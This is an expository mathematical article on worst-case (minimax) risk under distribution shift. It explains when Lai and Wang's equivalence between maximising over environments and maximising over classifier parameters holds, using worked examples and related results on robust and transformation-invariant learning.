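# When worst-case risk over environments equals worst-case risk over classifier parameters

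## What are the two minimax formulations?

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it encounters in use. In the standard example, from image classification, most training photographs of cows show green pasture and most of those of camels show desert. A neural network can get its training error close to zero by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will then misclassify an ordinary cow standing on sand. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) treats this case as a thought experiment, and *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) begins with a version of it.

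One response is to train for the worst case. The designer specifies a family of data conditions that the model might face and looks for the model whose highest error across them is as small as possible. This is called a minimax problem because it minimises a maximum. Lai and Wang prove that, under certain assumptions, one can replace the family of data conditions with a family of settings for the model's final stage and leave the data unchanged.

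### Environments, risk and worst-case risk

An environment $e$ is a condition under which someone collects data: a hospital, a decade, a kind of background. Each environment has its own joint distribution $P_e$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. A loss function $\ell$ scores a prediction against the true label, for instance by squared error. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

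$$R(f,e)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

and its worst-case risk over a family $\mathcal{E}$ of environments is $\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R(f,e)$.

Arjovsky distinguishes two families of environments, the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$, which are usually few, and the set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ of environments that may occur once the model is in use. The goal concerns $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, but the data come from $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$. The two can differ greatly, as one of his examples shows. Let $X_1$ be standard Gaussian, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus standard Gaussian noise, and let $X_2$ be $\beta Y$ plus further standard Gaussian noise. Only the coefficient $\beta$ varies between environments. It is 10 or 20 in the training environments, but can be any real number in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.

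Predicting $Y$ with $X_2/15$ gives a mean squared error of about 0.23 in both training environments, while predicting it with $X_1$ gives an error of 1. So $X_2/15$ has both the lower average error and the lower worst-case error in training. But at $\beta=-200$ its error is about 411, while that of $X_1$ is still 1. Arjovsky insists on distinguishing the method of minimising the worst-case risk over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$ from the goal of achieving a small worst-case risk over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.

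### Why the worst case, and what speaks against it

The reason to use the maximum is that an average can hide poor performance in one environment behind good performance in others. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They fine-tuned a standard image network (ResNet50) on it in the usual way and measured 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. On a task of recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. These results are for networks of that period, but it is still true that misclassifying every example in a group that makes up 1.2% of the data lowers average accuracy by only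 1.2 points.

One could still average over environments but choose better weights, by assigning a probability to each environment that might occur. Arjovsky doesn't object to this in principle, but he doubts that people can often express what they know about future environments as a probability distribution. Even when they can, he thinks the integrals would often be intractable.

Critics of worst-case risk most often object that it is too conservative. The maximum over a broad family of environments may fall on one that never occurs in practice, and the learner then gives up accuracy elsewhere to guard against it. Sagawa and colleagues make this complaint about families that contain every distribution within some statistical distance of the training distribution. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), who use roughly this kind of family in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally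 Robust Optimization*, concede that their formulation is more conservative than methods that use knowledge of the relevant subpopulations, though they report good performance. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a family that admits environments with arbitrary labels makes the problem impossible, while one that is too narrow may omit the shift that matters. A general solution seems unlikely, because a worst-case guarantee depends mostly on the choice of family, which no theorem determines.

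The other standard objection is that some environments are noisier and so harder to predict, and the hardest can have the highest risk whatever the learner does. Suppose the learner must predict one constant $c$ in two environments under squared loss. In environment A the label is always 0. In environment B it has mean 1 and variance 4. The risks are $c^2$ in A and $(c-1)^2+4$ in B. The risk in B is larger for every $c$ below 2.5, so the minimax choice is $c=1$, which minimizes the risk in B. This choice has a risk of 1 in A, where $c=0$ would have given perfect prediction.

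An environment's regret is its risk minus the lowest risk attainable there. In the example the regrets are $c^2$ and $(c-1)^2$, so minimising the worst-case regret moves the choice to $c=1/2$, where the regret is 1/4 in each environment. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, constructed a pair of distributions with unequal noise for which minimising worst-case risk gives a worst-case regret of 0.21, while minimising worst-case regret gives 0.03. They add that neither solution is better under every distribution, which is also true in the example, where the minimax-regret choice raises B's risk from 4 to 4.25. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, show more generally that the minimax-regret solution does not depend on the noise levels if the model class contains each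 environment's true regression function.

Arjovsky notes a further weakness, which is that two predictors can have the same maximum risk because they tie in the hardest environment, even when one is plainly worse in an easy environment.

None of these objections is a reason to avoid rewriting a worst-case problem in terms of classifiers. But the rewriting doesn't resolve them either, because an objective that equals worst-case risk for every model is exactly as conservative and as sensitive to noise.

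### Splitting the predictor

Both formulations split the predictor into two functions. The feature extractor $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and the classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is $w\circ\Phi$. The function $w$ is called a classifier even when the prediction is a number, such as a house price. For the photographs, $\Phi$ might output one number for the animal's shape and another for the colour of the ground, and $w$ might be a pair of weights for adding them up.

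The environment formulation is

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ R(\Phi,e).$$

The classifier formulation is

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \max_{w\in\Omega}\ R(w\circ\Phi).$$

We can think of the maximisation as the move of an adversary who has seen the learner's $\Phi$. In the environment formulation, the adversary chooses the environment the data come from. If $\Phi$ relies on the colour of the ground, the adversary can raise the loss by choosing an environment full of cows on sand. In the classifier formulation, the photographs stay the same and the adversary chooses how to combine the features, for example by giving the ground colour a weight of 1, 0 or −1. The learner then needs features that keep the loss low on those photographs whichever member of $\Omega$ the adversary chooses.

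Here the opponent chooses the classifier $w$, whereas in ordinary training the learner fits it together with $\Phi$ to reduce the loss. The environment formulation has no $w$. There, Lai and Wang use $\Phi$ for the model's parameters, and in a related training objective they fix the classifier at 1, so that $\Phi$ is the entire predictor. The learner therefore controls only $\Phi$ in both problems.

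The set $\Omega$ must be restricted, because an adversary free to use every possible classifier $w$ could make any features perform badly. Lai and Wang assign each environment $e$ a classifier $w(e)$ to represent it, and $\Omega$ is the set of these classifiers. Their key assumption, Condition 2a, is that $R(\Phi,e)=R(w(e)\circ\Phi)$. They derive the equivalence of the two problems from this condition.

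The term "risk in environment $e$" has two meanings here. For Arjovsky, changing the environment changes the distribution over which one averages the loss, so a new environment brings new photographs. Lai and Wang average over one fixed list of $n$ training samples, and $e$ is an extra argument of the loss function. Because the samples are constants in their notation, they can drop the data from the classifier formulation, but their setup already differs from the example of cows appearing on beaches. We will call the fixed data on which one evaluates every classifier in $\Omega$ the reference data.

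### Maxima, suprema and mixtures

Writing "max" assumes that some environment attains the largest risk. One always does when there are finitely many environments, but may not when there are infinitely many. For example, if a predictor's risk in environment number $k$ is $1-1/k$, the risks approach 1 but never reach it. There is then no maximum, but the supremum, the smallest number that no risk exceeds, is 1. Zhao therefore writes the worst case with a supremum. Lai and Wang write a maximum and state what it requires: the worst-case risk is finite for at least one $\Phi$, a worst environment exists for every $\Phi$, and a best $\Phi$ exists. The second requirement can fail. In Arjovsky's example with unbounded $\beta$, the risk of $X_2/15$ grows without limit, so that predictor has no worst environment.

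Many papers enlarge the family of environments by allowing mixtures. A mixture of environments is a weighted average of their distributions, $\sum_k q_kP_k$, where the weights $q_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Drawing an example from the mixture means picking environment $k$ with probability $q_k$ and then drawing from $P_k$. For instance, a collection with 70% of its photographs from pastures and 30% from beaches is a mixture of the two environments. The convex hull of a set is the set of all weighted averages of its members. The convex hull of three points that do not lie on one line is a filled triangle, for example. The convex hull of a family of environments contains every mixture of them.

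This enlargement costs nothing. An expectation under a mixture is the same weighted average of the separate expectations, so for every predictor $f$

$$R\Big(f,\sum_k q_kP_k\Big)=\sum_k q_k\,R(f,P_k)\ \le\ \max_k R(f,P_k),$$

with equality when all the weight sits on a worst environment. The worst-case risk over all mixtures is therefore the worst-case risk over the original environments. Sagawa and colleagues use this fact to reduce an infinite family of mixtures to a maximum over a few groups. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, rely on the same linearity of risk in the distribution, which they credit to earlier work on extrapolating risks. Freni and colleagues extend the result to regret, which is not linear. The best attainable risk is a minimum of linear functions and hence concave in the distribution; subtracting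 it leaves a convex function, and a convex function on a convex hull of finitely many points still reaches its maximum at one of those points.

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) criticises the convex hull because it gives no way to adjust how conservative the solution is. Going back to the original environments will not help, since the worst-case risk is the same over both.

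The risk is linear in the distribution but generally not in the classifier's parameters, so the risk of an average of two classifiers is generally not the average of their risks. For example, with squared loss, a label of 0 and a feature equal to 1, the weights 1 and −1 each have risk 1, but their average, 0, has risk 0.

### Three claims that sound alike

The two formulations can be equivalent in several senses. In the strongest sense, their inner maxima are equal for every $\Phi$, meaning that the worst risk over environments equals the worst risk over classifiers. The two objectives are then the same function of $\Phi$, so they have the same minimum value and the same minimisers, if any exist. Freni and colleagues state their result about mixtures in this form, giving equality for every predictor first and equality of minimisers as a consequence.

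The converse is false. The functions $\Phi^2$ and $5\Phi^2+3$ of a single number $\Phi$ have the same minimiser, 0, but are not equal at any point. If we know only that two problems share a minimiser, we can substitute one for the other when the optimiser finds the exact solution, but we have no guarantee about a model whose training stopped early. Where Condition 2a holds, it guarantees the strong version.

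Swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum can change the value of either formulation, because it changes who moves first. For example, suppose there are two feature extractors and two environments. The first extractor has risk 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, and the second extractor has the reverse. If the learner moves first, the adversary picks the environment where the chosen extractor has risk 1, so the value is 1. If the adversary moves first, the learner picks the extractor with risk 0 in that environment, so the value is 0. Replacing each environment with a classifier that has the same risks produces the same gap in the classifier formulation, even though the two formulations' objectives agree for both extractors.

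## Why are the two worst-case risks equal?

In their Theorem 3.7, Lai and Wang show that the environment formulation and the classifier formulation are equivalent:

$$\min_{\Phi}\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R(\Phi,e)=\min_{\Phi}\max_{w\in\Omega}R(w\circ\Phi),\qquad \Omega=\{w(e):e\in\mathcal{E}\}.$$

The environment-to-classifier map $w(e)$ must satisfy Condition 2a, $R(\Phi,e)=R(w(e)\circ\Phi)$, for every environment $e$ and any features $\Phi$ the learner might choose.

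The proof is only a few lines long, and the main thing to understand is this condition. The condition is easier to understand after seeing it hold in a case small enough to check by hand.

### An example with rescaled inputs

Suppose the reference data are pairs $(x,y)$ with $y=x$ and $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=1$, and the loss is squared error. The feature extractor is $\Phi(x)=\phi x$, where the learner chooses the number $\phi$. Each of three environments multiplies the input by a different factor, $s=0.5$, 1 or 2, and leaves the label unchanged, much as a sensor's gain might differ from site to site.

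In environment $s$ the model receives $sx$ and predicts $\phi sx$, while the label is still $x$. Its risk is

$$R(\Phi,s)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi sx-x)^2\big]=(s\phi-1)^2.$$

If we instead keep the data fixed and use a classifier that multiplies the feature by $w$, the prediction is $w\phi x$ and the risk is $(w\phi-1)^2$. This equals the earlier risk for every $\phi$ if $w=s$. So $w(e)=s$ satisfies Condition 2a, and $\Omega=\{0.5,1,2\}$.

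We can see this with a dataset of two points, $x=1$ and $x=-1$, with $\phi=0.8$ and $s=2$. In the environment, the inputs become 2 and −2, the model predicts 1.6 and −1.6, and each prediction is off by 0.6, so the risk is 0.36. In the classifier version, the inputs stay at 1 and −1, the features are 0.8 and −0.8, and the classifier doubles them to 1.6 and −1.6. The risk is again 0.36 because doubling before or after multiplying by $\phi$ gives the same predictions.

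The worst-case risk at $\phi$ is the largest of $(0.5\phi-1)^2$, $(\phi-1)^2$ and $(2\phi-1)^2$. If $\phi$ is positive but small, the predictions fall furthest short at $s=0.5$. If it is large, they overshoot most at $s=2$. The two errors are equal in size when $1-0.5\phi=2\phi-1$, which gives $\phi=0.8$ and a worst-case risk of 0.36. Decreasing $\phi$ from 0.8 raises the risk at $s=0.5$, and increasing it raises the risk at $s=2$, so $\phi=0.8$ is the minimax solution.

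For comparison, a learner who minimises the average risk over the three environments chooses $\phi=(0.5+1+2)/(0.25+1+4)=2/3$, and one who fits only the reference data chooses $\phi=1$.

| Choice of $\phi$ | Risk at 0.5 | Risk at 1 | Risk at 2 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fits the reference data) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.417 |
| 2/3 (lowest average) | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
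| 0.8 (lowest worst case) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.253 |

The column headings 0.5, 1 and 2 can be read as values of $s$ or of $w$. The worst risk in each row is the same either way, so both formulations lead to $\phi=0.8$.

### The proof

The argument in Lai and Wang's appendix has two directions. Fix any feature extractor $\Phi$ and take any environment $e$. Its classifier $w(e)$ belongs to $\Omega$, because $\Omega$ contains the classifier of every environment. With Condition 2a this gives

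$$R(\Phi,e)=R(w(e)\circ\Phi)\le\max_{w\in\Omega}R(w\circ\Phi).$$

This holds for every environment, including the worst one, so the worst risk over environments is no larger than the worst risk over classifiers.

For the other direction, take any classifier $w$ in $\Omega$. Since $\Omega$ contains nothing except classifiers of environments, there is some $e$ with $w(e)=w$. Condition 2a now gives

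$$R(w\circ\Phi)=R(\Phi,e)\le\max_{e'\in\mathcal{E}}R(\Phi,e'),$$

so the worst risk over classifiers is no larger than the worst risk over environments. The two are therefore equal for this $\Phi$. Nothing depended on which $\Phi$ we fixed, so the two objectives are the same function of $\Phi$.

The risks $R(\Phi,e)$ for the environments $e$ form the same set of numbers as the risks $R(w\circ\Phi)$ for $w\in\Omega$, so they have the same maximum, if one exists.

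Lai and Wang require that a worst environment exist for every $\Phi$, which lets them write a maximum. The equality holds without this requirement, because the proof also works with suprema. When a worst environment exists, its classifier is a worst classifier, and any environment that maps to a worst classifier is a worst environment.

The proof uses only Condition 2a and the definition of $\Omega$. The family of environments can be finite or infinite, and $\Phi$ can be a single number or a large neural network. The risk need not be continuous or convex in $w$.

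### Is this a tautology?

We assumed that each environment has a classifier parameter with exactly the same risk, collected those parameters in a set, and concluded that the worst-case risk over the set equals the worst-case risk over the environments. I think this is an accurate description of the proof, and it may leave a reader feeling cheated.

But the assumption is a substantive claim about how the data change, and it is easy to underrate because of the order of its quantifiers. It requires each environment to have one classifier that works for every $\Phi$. Finding a separate classifier for each pair of an environment and a $\Phi$ is much easier, because each classifier then has to match only a single number.

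To see the difference, suppose the reference data are the same as in the example, but an environment leaves the inputs unchanged and sets every label to 0. The model's risk there is $\phi^2$. At $\phi=1$ the risk is 1. A classifier matches this on the reference data if $(w-1)^2=1$, so $w$ is 0 or 2. At $\phi=2$ the risk is 4, which requires $(2w-1)^2=4$, so $w$ is 1.5 or −0.5. Each of these values of $\phi$ has a matching classifier, but no single classifier matches at both, so Condition 2a fails.

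Letting $\Omega$ change with $\Phi$ would make the two worst-case risks equal again wherever matching classifiers exist, but the result would be of little use. The adversary's options would change every time the learner adjusted the features, and working out those options would require already knowing the risk in each environment.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) calls the conditions of the 2024 paper mild and includes the "representability of w by e" among them. The word fits the technical conditions well enough, but I would not apply it to all the theorem's assumptions, because representability in the exact form of Condition 2a depends on the kind of shift, as the next section discusses.

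### What the other conditions are for

Theorem 3.7 also assumes Conditions 1, 3 and 4b, which require the functions involved to be measurable, the feature extractor to be uncorrelated with the environment variable, and the risk to be integrable.

In our game, the learner commits to one feature extractor $\Phi$ before the adversary moves, so $\Phi$ must be the same in every hospital. The proof therefore fixes $\Phi$ before varying the environment $e$.

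Measurability and integrability concern averages over environments, and the minimax problem contains no such averages. Lai and Wang need both conditions because their paper is mainly about a training objective that combines an average risk with a penalty on how steeply the risk changes with the classifier. Averaging over classifiers requires a probability distribution on $\Omega$. Wang and colleagues use the distribution induced by the environments, in which the probability of a set of classifiers is the probability of drawing an environment that maps into it. Measurability ensures that this probability exists, and integrability ensures that the average risk is finite.

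This matters when several environments share a classifier, which the theorem permits. We can add a fourth environment to the scaling example that doubles the input and then flips the signs of both input and label. The model receives $-2x$ and predicts $-2\phi x$, but the label is $-x$, so its risk is $(2\phi-1)^2$, the same as at $s=2$. The two environments have different data unless the distribution of $x$ is symmetric, but the map sends both to $w=2$. The set $\Omega$ therefore still has three members, and the minimax solution is still 0.8 because repeating a value doesn't change a maximum.

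The average risk depends on the probability of each classifier. If the four environments are equally likely, classifier 2 must have probability 1/2, and the average risk is lowest at $\phi=5.5/9.25\approx0.595$. Weighting the three classifiers equally would instead give $\phi=2/3$, which minimizes the average over classifiers rather than over environments.

Rules for changing variables in optimisation often require more than the theorem does. For instance, lecture notes on convex optimisation from Carnegie Mellon University give the rule for a bijective map, which pairs each value of the new variable with exactly one value of the old, so a solution can be translated back without ambiguity. In the example with four environments, if $w=2$ is a worst classifier, both environments that map to it are worst environments, so the classifier does not identify a single one. This does not affect the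 learner, because it minimises over $\Phi$, which the map leaves unchanged.

### Environments of probability zero

Condition 2a is a stronger version of Condition 2, which requires the risks to agree only under the probability measure on environments and so allows exceptions that have probability zero. Those exceptions don't affect the average risk, but they can change the worst-case risk.

Suppose $s$ is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 2, and at exactly $s=1.3$ the model has a risk of 9 for every $\phi$. No classifier reproduces this failure. The probability of drawing exactly 1.3 is zero, so the average risk over environments still equals the average over classifiers. But at $\phi=0.8$ the worst risk over environments is 9, while the worst risk over the classifiers between 0.5 and 2 is 0.36.

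Another way to close this gap is to change the maximum instead of the condition. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) assumes a probability distribution over environments and replaces the maximum with the essential supremum, the smallest bound that holds for almost every environment. This excludes the faulty environment at 1.3. With essential suprema on both sides and the induced distribution on $\Omega$, Condition 2 is enough for the equality. However, the guarantee no longer covers every environment in the family, so it may not suit a designer who added a rare failure on purpose.

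Eastwood and colleagues introduce the essential supremum mainly as a step towards a less cautious objective. They note that it is often equal to the ordinary worst case and no less conservative. They propose minimising a quantile of the risk instead, which is a level that the risk stays at or below with a chosen probability $\alpha$. Classifiers can still replace environments in this objective, because under Condition 2 the risk has the same distribution whether one draws an environment or a classifier from the induced distribution.

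In the original scaling example with three equally likely environments, setting $\alpha=0.5$ means minimising the median risk. The lowest possible median is 1/9, and both $\phi=2/3$ and $\phi=4/3$ attain it, but their worst-case risks are 0.444 and 2.78 respectively. The two solutions would tie under either formulation, so neither formulation would favour the safer one, $\phi=2/3$.

### What if $\Omega$ is the wrong set?

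In practice someone has to choose the classifiers, and may choose too many or too few. Let $\Omega^-$ be a subset of the correct $\Omega$, and let $\Omega^+$ be a set that contains it. Adding members to a set can raise a maximum over it but cannot lower it, so for every $\Phi$

$$\max_{w\in\Omega^-}R(w\circ\Phi)\ \le\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R(\Phi,e)\ \le\ \max_{w\in\Omega^+}R(w\circ\Phi).$$

The minimum values over $\Phi$ are ordered the same way. A set that is too small gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk, and a set that is too large gives an upper bound.

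The lower bound is the dangerous one because it can understate the worst-case risk. If we leave the classifier 2 out of the scaling example, the learner balances 0.5 against 1 and chooses $\phi=4/3$, with an apparent worst-case risk of 0.111. But the environment $s=2$ is still possible, and the risk there is 2.78. If the learner had ignored robustness and fitted the reference data, its worst-case risk would have been only 1.

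An upper bound is a valid guarantee, but minimizing it can lead the learner to a worse $\phi$. Suppose we add a classifier with parameter 3 that corresponds to no environment. The learner now balances 0.5 against 3, chooses $\phi=4/7\approx0.571$ and gets a worst-case risk of 0.510. The worst-case risk over the real environments is also 0.510 at this $\phi$, so the reported figure is accurate. But the learner could have achieved 0.36 if it hadn't guarded against a rescaling that never occurs.

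Adding the classifier −1 makes the result worse. Its risk is $(\phi+1)^2$, which exceeds 1 for every positive $\phi$, while the risk of the classifier 2 exceeds 1 for every negative $\phi$. The best choice is therefore $\phi=0$, so the model predicts 0 for every input and has a risk of 1 everywhere. The result is the same if the adversary may use any real number. Wang and colleagues write the classifier formulation as a maximum over $w$ without naming a set, although they use $\Omega$ in other formulas. If we took that expression literally here, the risk would be unbounded for every $\phi$ except 0.

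Some errors in the set of classifiers don't change the worst-case risk. We could replace $\{0.5,1,2\}$ with the whole interval from 0.5 to 2, because $(w\phi-1)^2$ is convex in $w$ and so reaches its maximum at an end of the interval. For the same reason, we could drop the classifier 1. Both changes rely on the risk being convex in $w$, whereas adding mixtures of environments leaves the worst-case risk unchanged for any loss.

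A subtler mistake is to pair the right $\Omega$ with the wrong reference data. Suppose the reference environment is $s=2$, so the fixed inputs are $2x$. Environment $s$ then corresponds to $w=s/2$, the correct set is $\{0.25,0.5,1\}$, and the solution is again $\phi=0.8$. If we kept the old set $\{0.5,1,2\}$, the classifiers would reproduce the effect of rescaling $x$ by 1, 2 and 4. The learner would choose $\phi=0.4$ and compute a worst-case risk of 0.36, which equals the correct minimum value. But at $\phi=0.4$ the risk in environment $s=0.5$ is 0.64. Someone who compared only the minimum values of the two problems would miss the error.

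Suppose the map is inexact, so that $R(\Phi,e)$ and $R(w(e)\circ\Phi)$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every $\Phi$ and $e$. Then the two worst-case risks also differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every $\Phi$. A solution of the classifier formulation therefore has a worst-case risk over environments within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible, because the two worst-case risks can differ by $\varepsilon$ at the chosen $\Phi$ and by another $\varepsilon$ at the best one.

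For example, suppose we should rescale by 2 but use the classifier 1.9 instead. The learner chooses $\phi=0.833$ and calculates a worst-case risk of 0.340, but the true worst-case risk is 0.444. If we restrict $\phi$ to between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.19, so the guarantee allows the true worst-case risk to exceed the best possible by up to 0.38. It actually exceeds it by 0.084.

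## When can a change of environment be written as a change of classifier?

Condition 2a requires each environment to have a single classifier that reproduces that environment's risk for every feature extractor. Whether such a classifier exists depends first on what we count as a classifier.

### Classifiers that carry the environment's name

Lai and Wang define the risk in environment $e$ as

$$R(w\circ\Phi,e)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathcal{L}\big(w\circ\Phi(x_i),y_i,e\big),$$

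so the environment is an argument of the loss function $\mathcal{L}$. Condition 2a equates the risk in an environment with $R(w(e)\circ\Phi)$, where $e$ is no longer an argument of the loss. They give no separate formula for this second risk, and the meaning of the condition depends on how we fill the gap.

Suppose the risk may depend on anything attached to $w(e)$, including a label that names the environment. If $e$ is hospital 3, we can then let $w(e)$ be the identity function with the label "hospital 3" and define its risk as the loss in hospital 3. Condition 2a then holds by definition for every possible shift. But $\Omega$ is only a relabeled list of hospitals, so the theorem is true but has no consequences for distribution shift.

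The more useful reading is that $w(e)$ is an ordinary function of the features, evaluated on the reference data with a loss $\ell$ that does not depend on $e$:

$$R(w(e)\circ\Phi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(w(e)(\Phi(x_i)),y_i\big).$$

On this reading the condition can fail. Take the two-point dataset $x=\pm1$ with $y=x$ and $\Phi(x)=\phi x$, and consider an environment that counts every squared error four times, so the risk is $4(\phi-1)^2$. At $\phi=1$ this risk is 0, so a classifier that reproduces it must map the feature 1 to 1 and the feature −1 to −1. At $\phi=-1$ the same classifier predicts −1 for $x=1$ and 1 for $x=-1$. Both predictions are off by 2, which gives a risk of 4, but the risk in the environment is 16. So no function of the feature, however complicated, matches the environment's risk at both values of $\phi$. A loss that takes $e$ as an argument can represent this environment,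 so the form of Lai and Wang's definition does not guarantee their condition.

From here on, "classifier" means an ordinary function of the features.

### Moving the change from the data to the predictor

Some environments do let us exchange a change in the data for a change in the model. Suppose environment $e$ takes each reference example $(x,y)$, replaces the input with $T(x)$ and keeps the label. Write $P_0$ for the distribution of the reference data and $R_0$ for the risk on it. Then for any predictor $f$

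$$R(f,e)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\big[\ell(f(T(x)),y)\big]=R_0(f\circ T).$$

The first equality holds because drawing an example from $e$ means drawing a reference example and transforming its input by $T$. The second holds because $f(T(x))$ is the output of the predictor $f\circ T$ at $x$. Both equalities hold for any loss, even if $T$ is not invertible.

*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) gives a small example in which the inputs are 1 and 2, both with label 0, and the transformation reverses the sign. A predictor that outputs 1 for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones makes no mistakes on the original data, but it is wrong on both −1 and −2. By the identity, we can find this error rate by composing the predictor with the sign reversal instead of changing the data. The composed predictor outputs 1 for positive inputs, so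 it is wrong on both 1 and 2.

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, built a learning theory on this identity. Their learner receives examples from one distribution $\mathcal{D}$ with binary labels and knows a collection $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations. It looks for a predictor whose worst error rate over the transformed distributions is nearly the best possible in a class $\mathcal{H}$:

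$$\sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(T(x))\ne y\big]\ \le\ \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,\sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[h(T(x))\ne y\big]+\varepsilon.$$

The number of examples this takes depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. For instance, predictors on a line that output "positive" to the right of some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points they can't label the left one positive and the right one negative.

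Let $\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}$ be the class of all composed predictors $h\circ T$. Montasser and colleagues prove that the learner succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it minimises the worst error on a sample whose size is of the order

$$\frac{\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T})+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof is short because the identity turns each pair of a predictor and an environment into one ordinary predictor on the original sample. The standard theory of how sample errors approach true errors then applies to all pairs at once.

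With finitely many transformations, $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T})$ is at most of the order of $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})+\log|\mathcal{T}|$, so doubling the number of environments adds only a constant to this bound. By contrast, the number of examples needed to learn from $k$ unrelated distributions grows linearly with $k$. The paper attributes the difference to knowledge of the transformations, which makes it possible to turn one draw from $\mathcal{D}$ into an example from every environment.

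Dependence on composed predictors can increase the number of examples needed. For every $k$, the paper constructs a class $\mathcal{H}$ of VC dimension 1 whose composed class $\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}$ has VC dimension at least $k$. It proves that any proper learner for this class, meaning one that must output a member of $\mathcal{H}$, needs a number of examples at least proportional to $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T})$.

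The construction starts with $3k$ points. For each set $P$ of $k$ points, a transformation $T_P$ sends all $3k$ points to new locations that no other transformation uses, and a predictor $h_P$ outputs "negative" only at the new locations of the points in $P$. The data consist of $2k$ of the original points, all with positive labels. If $P$ is the set of $k$ points left out of the data, $h_P$ makes no mistakes under any transformation. But a learner that has seen only $k$ examples cannot tell which of the other points were left out. If it outputs $h_Q$, the adversary chooses $T_Q$, and $h_Q$ is wrong on every data point in $Q$. On average, at least half the points in $Q$ are in the data, so the expected error is at least 1/4.

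A predictor that always outputs "positive" would be right every time in this construction, but it isn't in $\mathcal{H}$. The lower bound therefore applies only to proper learners, and the paper leaves open whether improper learners could succeed with fewer examples in general.

Linear transformations are much easier to handle. Suppose each predictor multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ and passes the result to some function $g$, as a neural network does. If $T$ is also a matrix, then $g(W(Tx))=g((WT)x)$, so the composed predictor is already in the class, with $WT$ in place of $W$. The VC dimension therefore doesn't increase, even with infinitely many transformations.

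Montasser and colleagues list convolutional networks among the architectures this covers, which seems too broad. The argument works only if $WT$ is an allowed first layer whenever $W$ is, and a convolutional layer allows only matrices that apply the same small filter at every position. If $T$ reorders the pixels, $WT$ is generally not such a matrix.

The paper's experiment does not test the worst-case guarantee. It trains a small network to compute functions such as the parity of a string of random bits, and the transformations permute the bits. Because the bits are uniformly random and the permutations don't change the correct answer, every transformed distribution is the same as the original. The worst error over environments is therefore the ordinary error, as the authors note.

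### What happens to the labels

The identity assumes that an input keeps its label when the environment changes it. This is natural when a hospital recalibrates a scanner, since the patient's diagnosis stays the same, but less natural when the environment changes which inputs are common.

Montasser and colleagues conclude from Brenier's theorem that a rich enough collection $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations can address arbitrary covariate shifts. Under mild assumptions, the theorem guarantees that for any two input distributions $P$ and $Q$, some transformation $T$ turns $P$ into $Q$. A covariate shift usually means that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct label at each input stays the same. Brenier's theorem concerns only the inputs, so it doesn't ensure that $x$ and $T(x)$ have the same correct label.

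Suppose the reference inputs are standard Gaussian and the correct label is the sign of the input. In the new environment, the inputs are Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and the correct label is still the sign. The transformation $T(x)=x+1$ gives exactly the right distribution of inputs, but it makes some labels wrong. For example, it moves the point −0.5, with its label of −1, to 0.5, where the correct label is 1. The same happens to every reference input between −1 and 0, which is 34% of the data. The sign function therefore has no errors in the real new environment but an error rate of 34% on the transformed data.

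No other transformation would do better, because moving the inputs doesn't change their labels. Half of the reference labels are positive, compared with 84% in the new environment. The argument from Brenier's theorem therefore works only if we also assume that the correct label is the same at $x$ and $T(x)$. Shao and colleagues explicitly assume that some labelling function fits the data perfectly and gives every transformed version of a data point the same label. This assumption is reasonable when the transformation rotates a photograph of a car, but poor when it is an arbitrary map between two distributions.

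### From the predictor to the classifier

Even when the labels travel with the inputs, the identity only replaces $f$ with $f\circ T$, which does not by itself satisfy condition 2a. If $f=w_0\circ\Phi$ for some fixed classifier $w_0$, then $f\circ T=w_0\circ\Phi\circ T$, so the transformation acts before the feature extractor, whereas a classifier acts after it. In the linear case above, the first layer absorbs the transformation. That layer belongs to $\Phi$, so the transformation changes the feature extractor rather than the classifier.

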